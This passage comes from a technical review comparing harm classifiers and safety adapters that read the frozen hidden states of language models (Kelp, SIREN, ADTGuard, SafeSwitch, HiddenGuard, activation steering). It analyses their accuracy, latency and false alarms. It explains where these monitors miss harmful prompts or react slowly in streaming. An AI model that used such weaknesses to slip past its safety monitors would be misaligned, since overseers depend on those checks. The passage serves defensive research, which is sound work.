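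An instruction placed after the text would not change the earlier hidden states, but the base model would have to process more tokens. Krishna and colleagues tested this as a separate method by asking the untrained base model for a verdict and reusing its KV cache. The method's AUC ranged from .57 to .98, and a trained linear probe did better in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

### Accuracy on four base models

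The tests cover hate speech (ToxiGen), unsafe prompts (AEGIS2.0), unsafe replies (BeaverTails) and factual errors in summaries (SummEdits). Krishna and colleagues also trained two kinds of separate guard. The small guard has the same shrunken architecture as the side network and started from the same imitation training, but it has no connections to the base model. The full guard is the base model with rank-32 LoRA adapters, so it needs a second pass. Both guards received a task instruction. The figures are AUCs on test data.

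| Dataset | Base model | Small guard | Linear probe | Bottleneck layers | Side network | Full guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B | .92 | .97 | .98 | .98 | .96 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | .92 | .98 | .98 | .99 | .96 |
| | Mistral-7B | .92 | .96 | .98 | .98 | .99 |
| | Gemma2-9B | .92 | .97 | .96 | .98 | .99 |
| AEGIS2.0 | Qwen2.5-7B | .90 | .90 | .92 | .93 | .90 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | .90 | .92 | .91 | .94 | .90 |
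| | Mistral-7B | .90 | .89 | .92 | .93 | .94 |
| | Gemma2-9B | .89 | .88 | .91 | .93 | .94 |
| BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B | .90 | .90 | .91 | .93 | .91 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | .89 | .91 | .90 | .92 | .91 |
| | Mistral-7B | .90 | .85 | .91 | .93 | .94 |
| | Gemma2-9B | .89 | .89 | .91 | .93 | .94 |
| SummEdits | Qwen2.5-7B | .61 | .83 | .83 | .88 | .88 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | .62 | .81 | .83 | .88 | .88 |
| | Mistral-7B | .59 | .62 | .72 | .90 | .92 |
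| | Gemma2-9B | .59 | .70 | .83 | .89 | .93 |

Classifiers that read frozen states lose very little accuracy on ordinary harm detection. On the three harm datasets, the side network scores .01 below the full guard with Mistral and Gemma and .01 to .04 above it with the Qwen models. Differences of .01 or .02 mean little on ToxiGen, whose test set has only 452 examples. The linear probe is usually within a few hundredths of the full guard, although it drops to .85 on BeaverTails with Mistral.

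### Hallucination detection and the price of frozen features

SummEdits is a harder test of the approach because the classifier has to compare specific claims in a document and its summary to decide whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency. With Gemma2-9B, the linear probe scored .70, the side network .89 and the full guard .93.

The three detectors differ more at a usable threshold than they do in AUC. If the scores of faulty and accurate summaries follow bell curves of equal width, at a false positive rate of 5% the probe would catch about 18% of the faulty summaries, the side network 54% and the full guard 67%.

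The probe did poorly because the base model, without an instruction to check the summary, is unlikely to record a contradiction in the one hidden state that the probe reads. The side network can use its own attention to compare the summary with the document. It also depends heavily on the base model's features, since the small guard, which is nearly the same network without the connections, scored only .59.

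Leaving the generator unchanged still leaves the side network .04 behind the full guard. The full guard can change how every layer encodes the document and the summary, and it has an instruction that specifies what to look for. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

The gap disappears with both Qwen models because the full guards did worse. The side networks scored between .88 and .90 with all four base models, while the full guards scored .92 and .93 with Mistral and Gemma and only .88 with Qwen. The Qwen full guards may have been poorly trained, since even the linear probes beat them on ToxiGen. Because training was unstable, Krishna and colleagues ran each Mistral and Gemma experiment three times and kept the run with the best validation result, but they don't describe doing this for Qwen. The Mistral and Gemma results are therefore the better guide to how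 much freezing the base model lowers the score.

### Operations and time

On Qwen2.5-7B, the side network adds 0.77% to the arithmetic for a text of 500 tokens and 0.84% for 1,000 tokens. The bottleneck layers add 0.18%. Adding the side network increased measured time by more, about 5%, from 1.960 to 2.065 seconds for a forward pass over 32 texts of 1,000 tokens.

The two figures differ because a graphics processor is inefficient at small tasks. Each layer of the side network needs several separate operations, and each operation takes a fixed time to start, however little arithmetic it does. Krishna and colleagues had not optimised their code and expect that more of the work could run in parallel. They timed only the processing of complete texts. During generation, the base model handles one token at a time, so this start-up time recurs at every token and the relative delay could be larger.

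### Labels for replies, decisions for tokens

A classifier head can score a reply at each token as the base model generates it. The hidden state at token $t$ depends only on the text up to that token, so the score rates the reply so far, and the system can stop a harmful reply before the user has read all of it. A guard that generates its verdict as text would have to generate a new verdict at every token to do the same.

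Training a head to score every token is difficult because most safety datasets label a whole reply as safe or harmful and do not mark where the harm begins. If the developer copies a harmful label to every token, the head learns that a harmless opening such as "Here are some steps" is harmful. Training only on the last token leaves the scores for earlier tokens unconstrained.

When a head checks a reply as it is generated, a single false alarm can block the whole reply. If the head wrongly flags each token of a safe reply with a probability of only 0.1%, independently of the others, it will flag at least one token in a 500-token reply with a probability of $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or 39%. Real scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a head that is accurate at the end of a reply can still raise too many false alarms to be useful for streaming.

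### ShieldHead and Kelp

Xuan, Mao and colleagues (*ShieldHead*, 2025) add a classification head next to the language-modelling head that reads the final layer's hidden state at every token of the reply. They train it with both token and sentence labels, and use a technique called label disambiguation to make the token labels more reliable. According to the abstract, the head has a delay of less than a millisecond, is about 300 times faster than earlier moderation models based on language models, and has about 99% fewer parameters than Llama Guard.

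Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, argue that the latest hidden state alone is a poor basis for a decision, because the base model shaped it to predict the next word. Their head, which has 20 million parameters, keeps a memory of the reply so far. At each token it compresses the hidden state from one layer, computes a candidate memory $\hat m_t$ from it and the previous memory $m_{t-1}$, and mixes the two:

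$$m_t' = (1 - z_t) \odot m_{t-1} + z_t \odot \hat m_t.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and $z_t$ is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the head also computes from the hidden state and the previous memory. Where $z_t$ is near 1, new evidence replaces the old memory, and where it is near 0, the memory stays the same. Kelp then extrapolates slightly in the direction of the latest change, and a linear layer turns the result into a score. Kelp summarises the prompt only once, at the start.

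Li and colleagues train this head from whole-reply labels by assuming that a harmful reply starts harmless and ends harmful. They label the first ten tokens of every reply "safe" and give the last ten the reply's own label. For the tokens in between, the training loss penalises frequent changes in the score and, according to the paper's text, any fall in predicted harm. (If the scores measure harm, the printed formula penalises rises instead, which is presumably a slip.) The assumption is reasonable for long replies but wrong for a reply that is harmful from its first words.

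Li and colleagues tested Kelp on replies written by the protected model itself. They collected 268,000 prompts with replies from ten open models. Another language model, Kimi-K2, labelled most of the replies and agreed with human labels on 97% of a test sample. In the streaming test, a reply counts as flagged if any of its tokens is flagged. The baselines in this table are the Kelp team's own versions of ShieldHead and of Krishna and colleagues' bottleneck layers. The column for flagging everything gives that rule's F1, $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of harmful replies.

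| Source of prompts | Harmful replies | Flag everything | ShieldHead | Bottleneck layers | Kelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 16% | .283 | .331 | .458 | .833 |
| S-Eval | 53% | .695 | .729 | .695 | .925 |
| MMSafetyBench (with images) | 55% | .710 | .710 | .710 | .802 |
| FigStep (with images) | 60% | .746 | .746 | .746 | .803 |

In five of the eight baseline results, the F1 score equals that of flagging every reply. The baselines could still recognise some harm, as the bottleneck layers scored .864 on S-Eval when judged only at the last token. Their scores in the middle of safe replies exceeded the threshold, so a higher threshold for streaming would probably have recovered some of the loss. Krishna and colleagues did not design the bottleneck layers for streaming, and Li and colleagues did not test the side network, which was the strongest of the Apple designs. The table is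 good evidence that token scores need their own supervision, but weaker evidence of how much better Kelp's architecture is.

An ablation on the WildGuard prompts supports the same interpretation. Adding the memory to a simple head raised the last-token F1 from .241 to .843, but the streaming F1 was only .509. Adding the new loss without the memory gave a streaming F1 of .412. Adding both gave .833.

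Kelp provides a second estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using frozen features. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two much larger guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 2, on the same training data. When evaluated at the end of the reply, Kelp's F1 was never more than two points below that of the better guard.

The head adds 0.42 milliseconds per token to Qwen3-8B, or 1.9% of the time for a 1,024-token reply. Li and colleagues measured this with a plain implementation in which the base model took about 22 milliseconds per token. The percentage would be higher on a faster server if the head's delay stayed the same. A head also loses some accuracy when it is used with a model other than the one whose replies it was trained on. Heads trained on Qwen3-14B's replies worked almost as well for Qwen3-8B as heads trained on its own replies, but heads trained on Llama's replies did noticeably worse.

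### SIREN

SIREN, the system in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reads all layers but only selected entries of the hidden states. It first averages each layer's hidden states over the whole text and trains a linear probe on each layer's average. A penalty on the probe's weights pushes most of them towards zero, and SIREN keeps the entries with the largest remaining weights. It then scales each layer's selected entries according to how well that layer's probe did on validation data, and passes them all to a small neural network.

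A small fraction of the entries carries most of the information. For Llama-3.2-1B, a classifier using 571 of the 32,706 available entries reached an average F1 of 84.0%, compared with 85.8% for one using 4,214. In Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes read the middle layers and scored about 79%, and combining layers added roughly eight points. The last layer did worse, probably because it mainly serves to predict the next token.

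On seven benchmarks, SIREN averaged 85.6% to 86.7% with four frozen base models, while guard models built from the same base models averaged 70.7% to 83.4%. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on those benchmarks' training data but used the guard models as released, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of reading internal states from that of familiar data. LoRA-Guard's results on BeaverTails have a similar problem.

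The paper's claim that guard models need about four times as much computation as SIREN is also hard to apply. Its formula counts the computation a guard uses to generate four tokens but omits most of what it uses to read the 128-token input. If SIREN needs its own pass over the text, it has to read the same input, and the two need almost the same amount of computation. If it reads the states from the generation pass, it adds tens of thousands of times less computation than a guard does.

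For streaming, SIREN averages over the reply so far and applies the same classifier at every token, with no further training. Averaging makes it slow to react, since a 20-token instruction after 480 harmless tokens makes up only 4% of the average. Jiao and colleagues still found that SIREN caught more harmful reasoning than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard trained for streaming. That test measured only recall on harmful text, so a detector that raised many false alarms could also have scored well.

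### ADTGuard: choosing layers for each token

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) uses a detector that can read different layers for each token. A small attention network, the router, computes a query vector from the prompt summary and the embeddings of the reply so far. Each layer of the base model has a learned key vector, and the layer's score is the inner product of the query and that key. The detector reads the four layers with the highest scores and weights them by a softmax over those scores. The base model still runs all its layers, so the selection affects only what the detector reads.

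Two recurrent networks then process the selected states. The first goes through the four layers from shallow to deep and summarises the evidence at the current token. The second carries a running state from token to token and produces the final score. The first network's summary controls how quickly the second updates its state, so the risk estimate can change faster at some tokens than at others. The detector has 15.6 million trainable parameters in total.

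Layer selection contributes little in the published ablation. Wei and colleagues started from a simple head with an F1 of 86.05% in streaming on the S-Eval prompts. Adding the router raised this to 86.09%, and adding the recurrent networks raised it to 87.51%. Reading several layers does help, since the complete system scored 93.57% with four layers and 91.87% with one. But three neighbouring layers, 20 to 22, accounted for 73% of all selections. Wei and colleagues did not test the complete system with a fixed set of four layers, which could well perform similarly.

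### ADTGuard: refining the token labels

Most of the improvement comes from the training targets. In the first pass over the data, every token of a harmful reply has the target 1. After that, the method uses the detector's own scores from the previous pass to estimate where the harm began. It takes every rise in the score, ignores every fall, and divides by the total of the rises. The running sum of these shares, $c_t$, climbs from near 0 to 1 over the reply. The new target is

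$$q_t = \beta + (1 - \beta)\,c_t,$$

where $\beta$ is 1 in the first pass, then 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. Tokens of safe replies always have the target 0.

Suppose the scores at five points in a harmful reply were 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The score rises by 0.1 and then by 0.4, so $c_t$ is 0, 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 1. In the second pass, with $\beta = 0.5$, the targets are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 1 and 1. If the scores stayed the same, the last two passes would use $c_t$ itself as the target, so the first target would be 0. In one reply that Wei and colleagues tracked, the average target over the first quarter fell from 1 to 0.06 across the five passes.

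Wei and colleagues prove that $q_t$ is the best compromise between the reply's label and $c_t$ under a standard measure of distance between probabilities. They take $c_t$ as given and do not show that it marks where the harm actually starts. If the detector's score first rises at a harmless but suspicious word, later training will reinforce that mistake.

The method removes many false alarms but misses more harmful replies. The S-Eval test set has 467 safe and 533 harmful replies. With the target fixed at 1 for every token of a harmful reply, the detector wrongly flagged 137 safe replies and missed 10 harmful ones. With refined targets, it wrongly flagged 38 and missed 31. The false positive rate fell from 29% to 8%, and recall from 98% to 94%. A higher threshold on the first detector would also have reduced both false alarms and recall, but Wei and colleagues report results only for a threshold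 of 0.5.

### ADTGuard's results and delay

Wei and colleagues trained a separate detector for each dataset and compared it with their own reruns of Kelp and SIREN on the same frozen model, Qwen3-8B Base. They also fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Stream, an 8-billion-parameter streaming guard, with LoRA. The figures are streaming F1 scores in percent. The first two datasets contain Qwen3-8B replies from the Kelp team's collection, and the others contain replies from older public datasets.

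| Dataset | ADTGuard | Kelp | SIREN | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval prompts | 93.6 | 88.3 | 79.8 | 92.8 |
| WildGuard prompts | 85.9 | 60.1 | 55.9 | 80.8 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.8 | 49.8 | 83.3 | 86.3 |
| BeaverTails | 87.4 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| WildGuard, original replies | 73.9 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 78.3 |

ADTGuard's large lead over Kelp depends on the low scores Kelp got when Wei and colleagues reran it. Li and colleagues had reported 92.5% and 83.3% for Kelp on the same two sets of Qwen3-8B replies, which would reduce ADTGuard's lead from 5.2 and 25.8 points to about 1.1 and 2.5. The rerun scored 49.8% on AEGIS2.0, below the 63% a detector would get by flagging everything. The same rerun on a Llama model reached 82.3%. Li and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B and Wei and colleagues used the base version, which may account for part of the difference.

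The rerun did show that SIREN is weaker in streaming. On the WildGuard prompts, it scored 78.9% at the end of the reply but only 55.9% in streaming, although Wei and colleagues had trained it on data from that collection. If false alarms caused the drop, the recall test in SIREN's own paper could not have detected it, because recall doesn't count false alarms.

ADTGuard compared better with fine-tuned guards when it classified replies as they streamed than when it classified them at the end. It had the best streaming score on four of the five datasets. At the end of the reply, it led only on S-Eval and trailed the best of four fine-tuned guards by 0.2 to 4.2 points on the others. ADTGuard was trained for five passes over the data and the fine-tuned guards for only one, so frozen features may lower scores somewhat more than these results suggest.

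Wei and colleagues calculated the F1 scores by replaying stored replies. The frozen model that read the replies had not written them, since it was the base version of Qwen3-8B, not the instruction-tuned one. The scores also do not reflect how early an alarm comes. An alarm on the last token of a harmful reply counts as a success, even though the user has already read nearly all of it.

ADTGuard adds 2.33 milliseconds per token, over five times Kelp's figure, though the two were measured on different hardware. With ADTGuard, a 1,024-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt took 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32, an increase of 12.4%. The system holds back each token until its check is complete, so the wait for the first token also grew, from 104 to 127 milliseconds. Even a detector with about 0.2% as many parameters as the base model can noticeably slow generation when the two run one after the other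 at every token.

### Checks on the generated text

All these designs freeze the base model, so none should change its text before the gate. Few of the papers test this or measure the quality of the replies users would receive.

| Design | Base model's weights | Measurement of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled Safety Adapters, classifiers only | Frozen | None |
| ShieldHead | Frozen, according to Li and colleagues | None in the abstract, which gives detection results, size and speed |
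| Kelp | Frozen | MT-Bench score after refusals replace flagged replies |
| SIREN | Frozen | None |
| ADTGuard | Frozen | Comparison of tokens with and without monitoring, for two prompts |

Kelp's result measures the effect of the gate. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's replies in 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Qwen3-8B scored 7.74 without moderation, 7.69 when Kelp judged finished replies and 7.66 when Kelp could stop a reply at any token. If a refusal scores about 1 point, these drops correspond to one or two wrongly blocked answers out of 160. Variation in GPT-4's ratings could also explain them. On the WildGuard prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 16.5% without moderation to 3.1% when Kelp judged finished replies and 2.0% when it could stop them at any token.

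Wei and colleagues ran two prompts with and without monitoring, and the generated tokens were identical for each prompt. One was a question about online violence, and ADTGuard released all 424 tokens of the answer. The other was a request for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. With the gate active, ADTGuard stopped that reply at token 105 of 236, after the user had received four taunts.

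## Moderation paths that change the generated text

A read-only head can only let a reply through or stop it. Krishna and colleagues also built steering adapters, which help choose the next token so that the system can turn a risky reply into a safe one. How much an adapter degrades ordinary replies depends on how often it is active and how good the text is when it is.

### Mixing two sets of logits

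The steering adapter reads the base model's hidden states, as the classifiers do, but it outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary. If $z_{\text{base}}$ and $z_{\text{adapter}}$ are the two sets of logits, the probabilities of the next token are

$$\text{softmax}\left(\lambda z_{\text{base}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{adapter}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the base model writes alone, exactly as it would without moderation. At $\lambda = 0$ the tokens come from the adapter's logits alone, although the adapter still needs the base model's hidden states.

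Averaging logits is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the two networks' probabilities and rescaling, so a token needs some support from both networks. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 64% under one network and 1% under the other gets a weight of $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.01}$, or 8%, before rescaling, while an ordinary average would give 32.5%.

An operator can change $\lambda$ at any time without retraining. Krishna and colleagues took the idea from earlier work that mixed the logits of two full models, one aligned and one unaligned. Their adapters instead reuse the base model's computation. The base model's KV cache stays valid because the base model processes the chosen tokens with its original weights. Later turns can still differ because the steered reply becomes part of the conversation.

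### Three adapters

Krishna and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, a chat model already tuned to follow instructions but not explicitly for safety. They trained every adapter on Anthropic's collection of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. The comparison was an ordinary LoRA adapter, trained on the same data and left on for every prompt. They measured conversational quality with MT-Bench and safety mainly with StrongREJECT, which scores how much useful help a reply gives to a harmful request.

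Krishna and colleagues began with the ladder side network, their best classifier. They trained it with $\lambda = 0$, so it had to produce the complete next-token distribution itself. It wrote poor text even though it had first learned to imitate the base model. They think this is probably because the network cannot start out as an exact copy of the base model and its hidden states are only one-sixteenth as wide. To generate text, the network has to rank tens of thousands of tokens at every step, rather than get one number right as a classifier does. Its good StrongREJECT score was partly an artefact, because a useless reply to a harmful request also counts as safe.

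Their improved side network predicts a correction to the base model's logits. They trained it with $\lambda = 0.5$ and added a cross-attention layer that gives it access to the base model's hidden states at other positions. At its best setting, $\lambda = 0.4$, it lowered the StrongREJECT score by 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score. Text quality fell quickly at lower values of $\lambda$.

This may be because lowering $\lambda$ after training exaggerates the correction. If training reaches the desired logits $z^*$ at $\lambda = 0.5$, then $z_{\text{adapter}} = 2z^* - z_{\text{base}} = z^* + (z^* - z_{\text{base}})$. At $\lambda = 0$ the system therefore applies the correction $z^* - z_{\text{base}}$ twice, while at $\lambda = 0.4$ it overshoots by only 20%.

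The last design copies the base model's final two layers and trains the copies with LoRA. Before training, the copies produce exactly the base model's logits, so the adapter does not have to learn to write. With $\lambda = 0$, this design lowered the StrongREJECT score by 86% and kept 92% of the MT-Bench score. The ordinary LoRA adapter lowered the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 90% of the MT-Bench score. The duplicated layers add 6.3% to the base model's arithmetic, compared with 0.7% for the correcting side network.

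Keeping the safety parameters separate did little to protect conversational quality while the adapter was always on. The duplicated layers reduced it nearly as much as changing the whole model with LoRA did.

### Switching the adapter on for unsafe prompts

Krishna and colleagues then added a gate that sets $\lambda$ using their side-network classifier for unsafe prompts. $\lambda$ is 1 if the classifier classifies the prompt as safe and, in the results below, 0 otherwise.

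| System | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unchanged | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Ordinary LoRA, always on | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Duplicated layers, gated | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |
| Correcting side network, gated | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |

The gated side network was about as safe as LoRA and lost roughly half as much on the general-knowledge test MMLU and a quarter as much on MT-Bench. Its eight-point lead on JailbreakBench could be due to chance, since that test has only 100 harmful requests. The duplicated layers kept the full MT-Bench score but were less safe. Including the gate, the side network adds less than 2% to the arithmetic and the duplicated layers add less than 8%.

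Much of the benefit comes from the gate. The duplicated layers kept 92% of the MT-Bench score without it and 100% with it. An ordinary LoRA adapter behind the same gate might also lose much less on harmless prompts, but Krishna and colleagues did not test one. It would need a second pass over each flagged prompt, unless the developer trained it as an Activated LoRA adapter that takes effect only when the reply begins.

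Most developers should also expect smaller safety gains than these, because Zephyr started with little safety training and a model that already refuses most harmful requests has less room to improve.

### What the lost MMLU points reveal about the gate

Krishna and colleagues do not report how often the gate fired on MMLU, but we can infer a minimum from their scores. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the system gives exactly the base model's answer when the gate stays off. Only questions that set off the gate can change from right to wrong, so the percentage of questions that did so must be at least as large as the drop in score in percentage points.

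With the duplicated layers, the score fell from 51.20 to 50.15, so the gate fired on at least 1.05% of the questions. With the side network, it fell to 48.69, so the gate fired on at least 2.51%, or about 350 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. Both systems use the same classifier on the same questions, so the higher bound applies to both. These bounds are inferred from the scores. Small rounding differences between runs can change a few greedy answers, but they are unlikely to cause a net loss of 350 correct answers.

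The true share is probably higher. If the gate fires on a share $G$ of the questions, and accuracy on those questions falls from $a_{\text{base}}$ to $a_{\text{adapter}}$, then

$$\text{loss} = G\,(a_{\text{base}} - a_{\text{adapter}}).$$

The minimum of 2.51% assumes that the base model answered every flagged question correctly and the adapter answered every one wrongly. If the base model got about 51% of the flagged questions right, as it did on the rest, then $G$ is at least 4.9%, even if the adapter got none of them right. MMLU covers subjects such as virology and computer security, which may explain some of the false alarms.

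The gate can fire on harmless conversations even when the benchmark score is unchanged. The duplicated layers matched the base model on MT-Bench, while the side network, using the same gate, lost 0.18 points. If that loss is not noise in the ratings, the gate fired on some harmless conversations in both systems, and the duplicated layers answered them better than the side network did.

### Harmful prompts that the gate misses

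The gate also misses some harmful prompts. When it does, the adapter stays off and the user gets the unprotected base model's answer. The duplicated layers lowered the StrongREJECT score by 86% without the gate and by 81% with it.

The adapter alone leaves 14% of the base model's harmfulness score, and the gated system leaves 19%. If the prompts the gate missed resemble the others, their score is 100% of the base model's instead of 14%, so these figures suggest that the gate missed roughly 6% of the harmful prompts.

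### A refusal head on the output layer

*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeSwitch, a system that changes only the last step of the computation. Its adapter is a matrix $T_R$ of the same size as the language-modelling head $T$. When the gate is on, the system computes the logits as $(T + T_R)h$ instead of $Th$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. All earlier layers keep their weights and cached keys and values.

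The gate multiplies the probability that the prompt is harmful by the probability that the base model will comply with it. Small neural networks estimate both probabilities from hidden states, and the gate turns on the refusal head when the product exceeds 0.5. If the base model is about to refuse anyway, the product is small and the refusal head stays off. Han and colleagues estimate compliance only after the base model has generated three tokens, because the opening of a reply helps predict whether it will be a refusal.

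Four chat models were tested with the refusal head off, always on and gated. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates the chat model's reply above a reference answer, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval, off | Always on | Gated | TriviaQA, off | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.58 | 17.17 | 30.60 | 68.10 | 66.90 | 68.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.88 | 20.09 | 34.88 | 53.70 | 51.45 | 53.70 |
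| Yi-1.5-9B | 28.60 | 16.11 | 26.98 | 44.55 | 37.85 | 44.55 |
| Ministral-8B | 37.69 | 3.55 | 32.17 | 58.40 | 25.05 | 58.40 |

The gate recovered almost all of the lost performance on TriviaQA but left losses of 1.6 to 5.5 points on AlpacaEval, where requests are open-ended. On harmless requests that look harmful, scores fell by 9 to 23.5 points. Han and colleagues found that the gate misclassified questions about historical events and about violent games or films as harmful. Testing on TriviaQA alone would have made the gate seem almost error-free, because short factual questions rarely look dangerous.

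On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the models' compliance rates fell from 58–81% to 7–11%. The abstract's claim of a reduction of more than 80% is correct for that benchmark, but on TrustLLM, the other safety benchmark, the reduction was 61–74%.

Han and colleagues also trained the refusal head on refusals to requests from both benchmarks. When they used only TrustLLM's requests, Llama complied with 29.56% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.56%. A gate that recognises an unfamiliar kind of request helps little if the adapter has not been trained to refuse it.

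### Redacting single tokens

A system can also change the text the user sees without changing what the base model writes next. *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with two thresholds. The system enters redaction mode when a score computed from the text so far crosses the first threshold. In that mode, a small transformer called the router scores each token, and the system prints a redaction mark in place of any token that scores above the second.

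The original token stays in the context, so the base model writes its ordinary reply and the user sees it with some words blacked out. A false alarm hides a word without changing the sentences that follow. When the answer really is harmful, however, the base model continues it, and the system has to catch every later token that needs hiding.

The router's formula also uses tokens before and after the one it evaluates, but the published procedure prints or redacts each token immediately. A system that follows the formula would have to delay printing each token until the later tokens have been generated.

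Redaction lowered the three tested models' scores by 0.2, 1.4 and 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.1 to 0.2 points on MT-Bench. These losses are small but hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of at least 99.97% for the score that triggers redaction mode. Since the base model's own continuation does not change, a loss of 1.4 points should mean that redaction altered at least 1.4% of the graded answers, assuming deterministic decoding. The score may be much less accurate on exam questions than on Mei and colleagues' own test data, or the software may have changed the base model's computation. Mei and colleagues describe the LoRA matrices as a source of signals only, but their training pseudocode adds the matrices to the weights.

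On Llama-3-8B, redaction reduced the success rates of five attack methods from 11.6–40.0% to 0.9–6.8%. The router's F1 score exceeded the advertised 90% only under the looser of two scoring rules. Under the strict rule, it was between 85% and 88%.

### Steering the hidden states

Activation steering changes the model's hidden states. Researchers average the hidden states of prompts that a model refuses, subtract the average for prompts it answers, and call the difference the refusal vector $r$. During generation, they replace the hidden state $h$ with $h + \gamma r$ at selected layers, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the steering. This pushes the model towards refusing all requests, including harmless ones.

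Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds the steering vector only for some prompts. According to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), it compares the prompt's hidden state with a separate condition vector once, before generation, and steers every token if the similarity passes a threshold. The result depends heavily on the layer, the threshold and whether high or low similarity triggers steering.

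*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a matrix $\Delta$, so that the new state is $h + \gamma \Delta h$. The method fits $\Delta$ to map the hidden states of a sample of harmless prompts to nearly zero and those of malicious prompts to the refusal vector $r$. Suppose harmless states look like $(1, 0)$ and malicious ones like $(1, 1)$. If $\Delta$ multiplies $r$ by the state's second entry and $\gamma = 1$, the harmless state doesn't change and the malicious one has all of $r$ added to it. A harmless prompt with an unusual state of $(1, 0.5)$ would get half of $r$. The protection therefore depends on how well the sample covers real harmless prompts.

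The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and the average share of jailbreak attacks that each system blocked, all in percent.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Refusal vector always on | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81 | 65 | 0 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 45 | 37 | 0 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attacks blocked | 48 | 100 | 81 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 96 | 1 | 0 | 95 |
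| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 67 | 2 | 0 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attacks blocked | 21 | 100 | 67 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 79 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 44 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B, attacks blocked | 25 | 99 | 73 | 98 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the models' mathematical ability. Sheng and colleagues attribute CAST's zeros to a gate that classified mathematics prompts as malicious. But they were testing a competitor's method that is hard to tune, and a score of zero on three models suggests that a poor setting was at least partly to blame. Llama still scored 65% on GSM8K with their own refusal vector applied to every prompt, so a misfiring gate alone does not explain CAST's result.

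An independent test gave less favourable results for steering methods as a group. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested CAST, AlphaSteer and two other steering methods on four models, using 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered. For each prompt, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts that shared the original's structure or its most dangerous words. A good method should make the model refuse the harmful variants and still answer the harmless prompts.

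Canesse and colleagues found that MMLU scores could stay almost unchanged while the steered models refused many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. General ability tests contain few questions close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, where a gate makes most of its mistakes.

*GAPS* (Haider, 2026) estimates the typical range of each entry in the hidden state for wanted and unwanted text. It steers an entry only if that entry separates the two well and its current value fits the unwanted text better. A false alarm therefore disturbs only part of the hidden state.

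### Routing to a safety adapter

Other designs keep the steering in LoRA adapters and use the gate to set how much they contribute. *MoGU* (2024) trains one adapted version of the model to answer every instruction and another to reject every instruction, and a router in each adapted layer weights the two. This design has no setting that corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Even a harmless prompt goes to the version trained to answer, which is a retrained model, so the output can differ from the original model's. *MoGU V2* (2025) claims that its revised router makes the model much more secure without making it less usable.

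*CLEAR* keeps the base model available and adds a single safety adapter, which a gate scales by the prompt's estimated risk. The adapter learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe replies, while the gate learns from both harmful and harmless prompts. The gate's training loss gives extra weight to pairs in which the harmless prompt scores nearly as high as the harmful one, or higher.

On Llama-3-8B, *CLEAR* lowered the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench from 32.3% to 0.5%. The model's GSM8K accuracy with CLEAR was 73.46%, about seven points higher than with safety training or an always-on LoRA adapter. On Gemma-2-2B, the advantage was about four points. The model has to process every prompt twice, because the scaled adapter changes the keys and values computed in the gate's pass.

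*SafeRI* (2026), a system for models that take images as well as text, uses a gate to control at every token whether its adapter is on. Once the gate opens, it stays open for a fixed number of tokens. While it is closed, the frozen model alone determines the next token, so the reply is identical to the original until the gate first opens. After that, the model continues from text that the adapter influenced, so closing the gate again does not restore the original reply.

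### Hard and smooth gates

A hard gate applies the full intervention above a threshold and none below it. Every prompt below the threshold gets exactly the base model's text, a guarantee that is easy to state and test. However, two nearly identical prompts on either side of the threshold can get completely different replies, and a harmless prompt just above it gets the full effect of the adapter.

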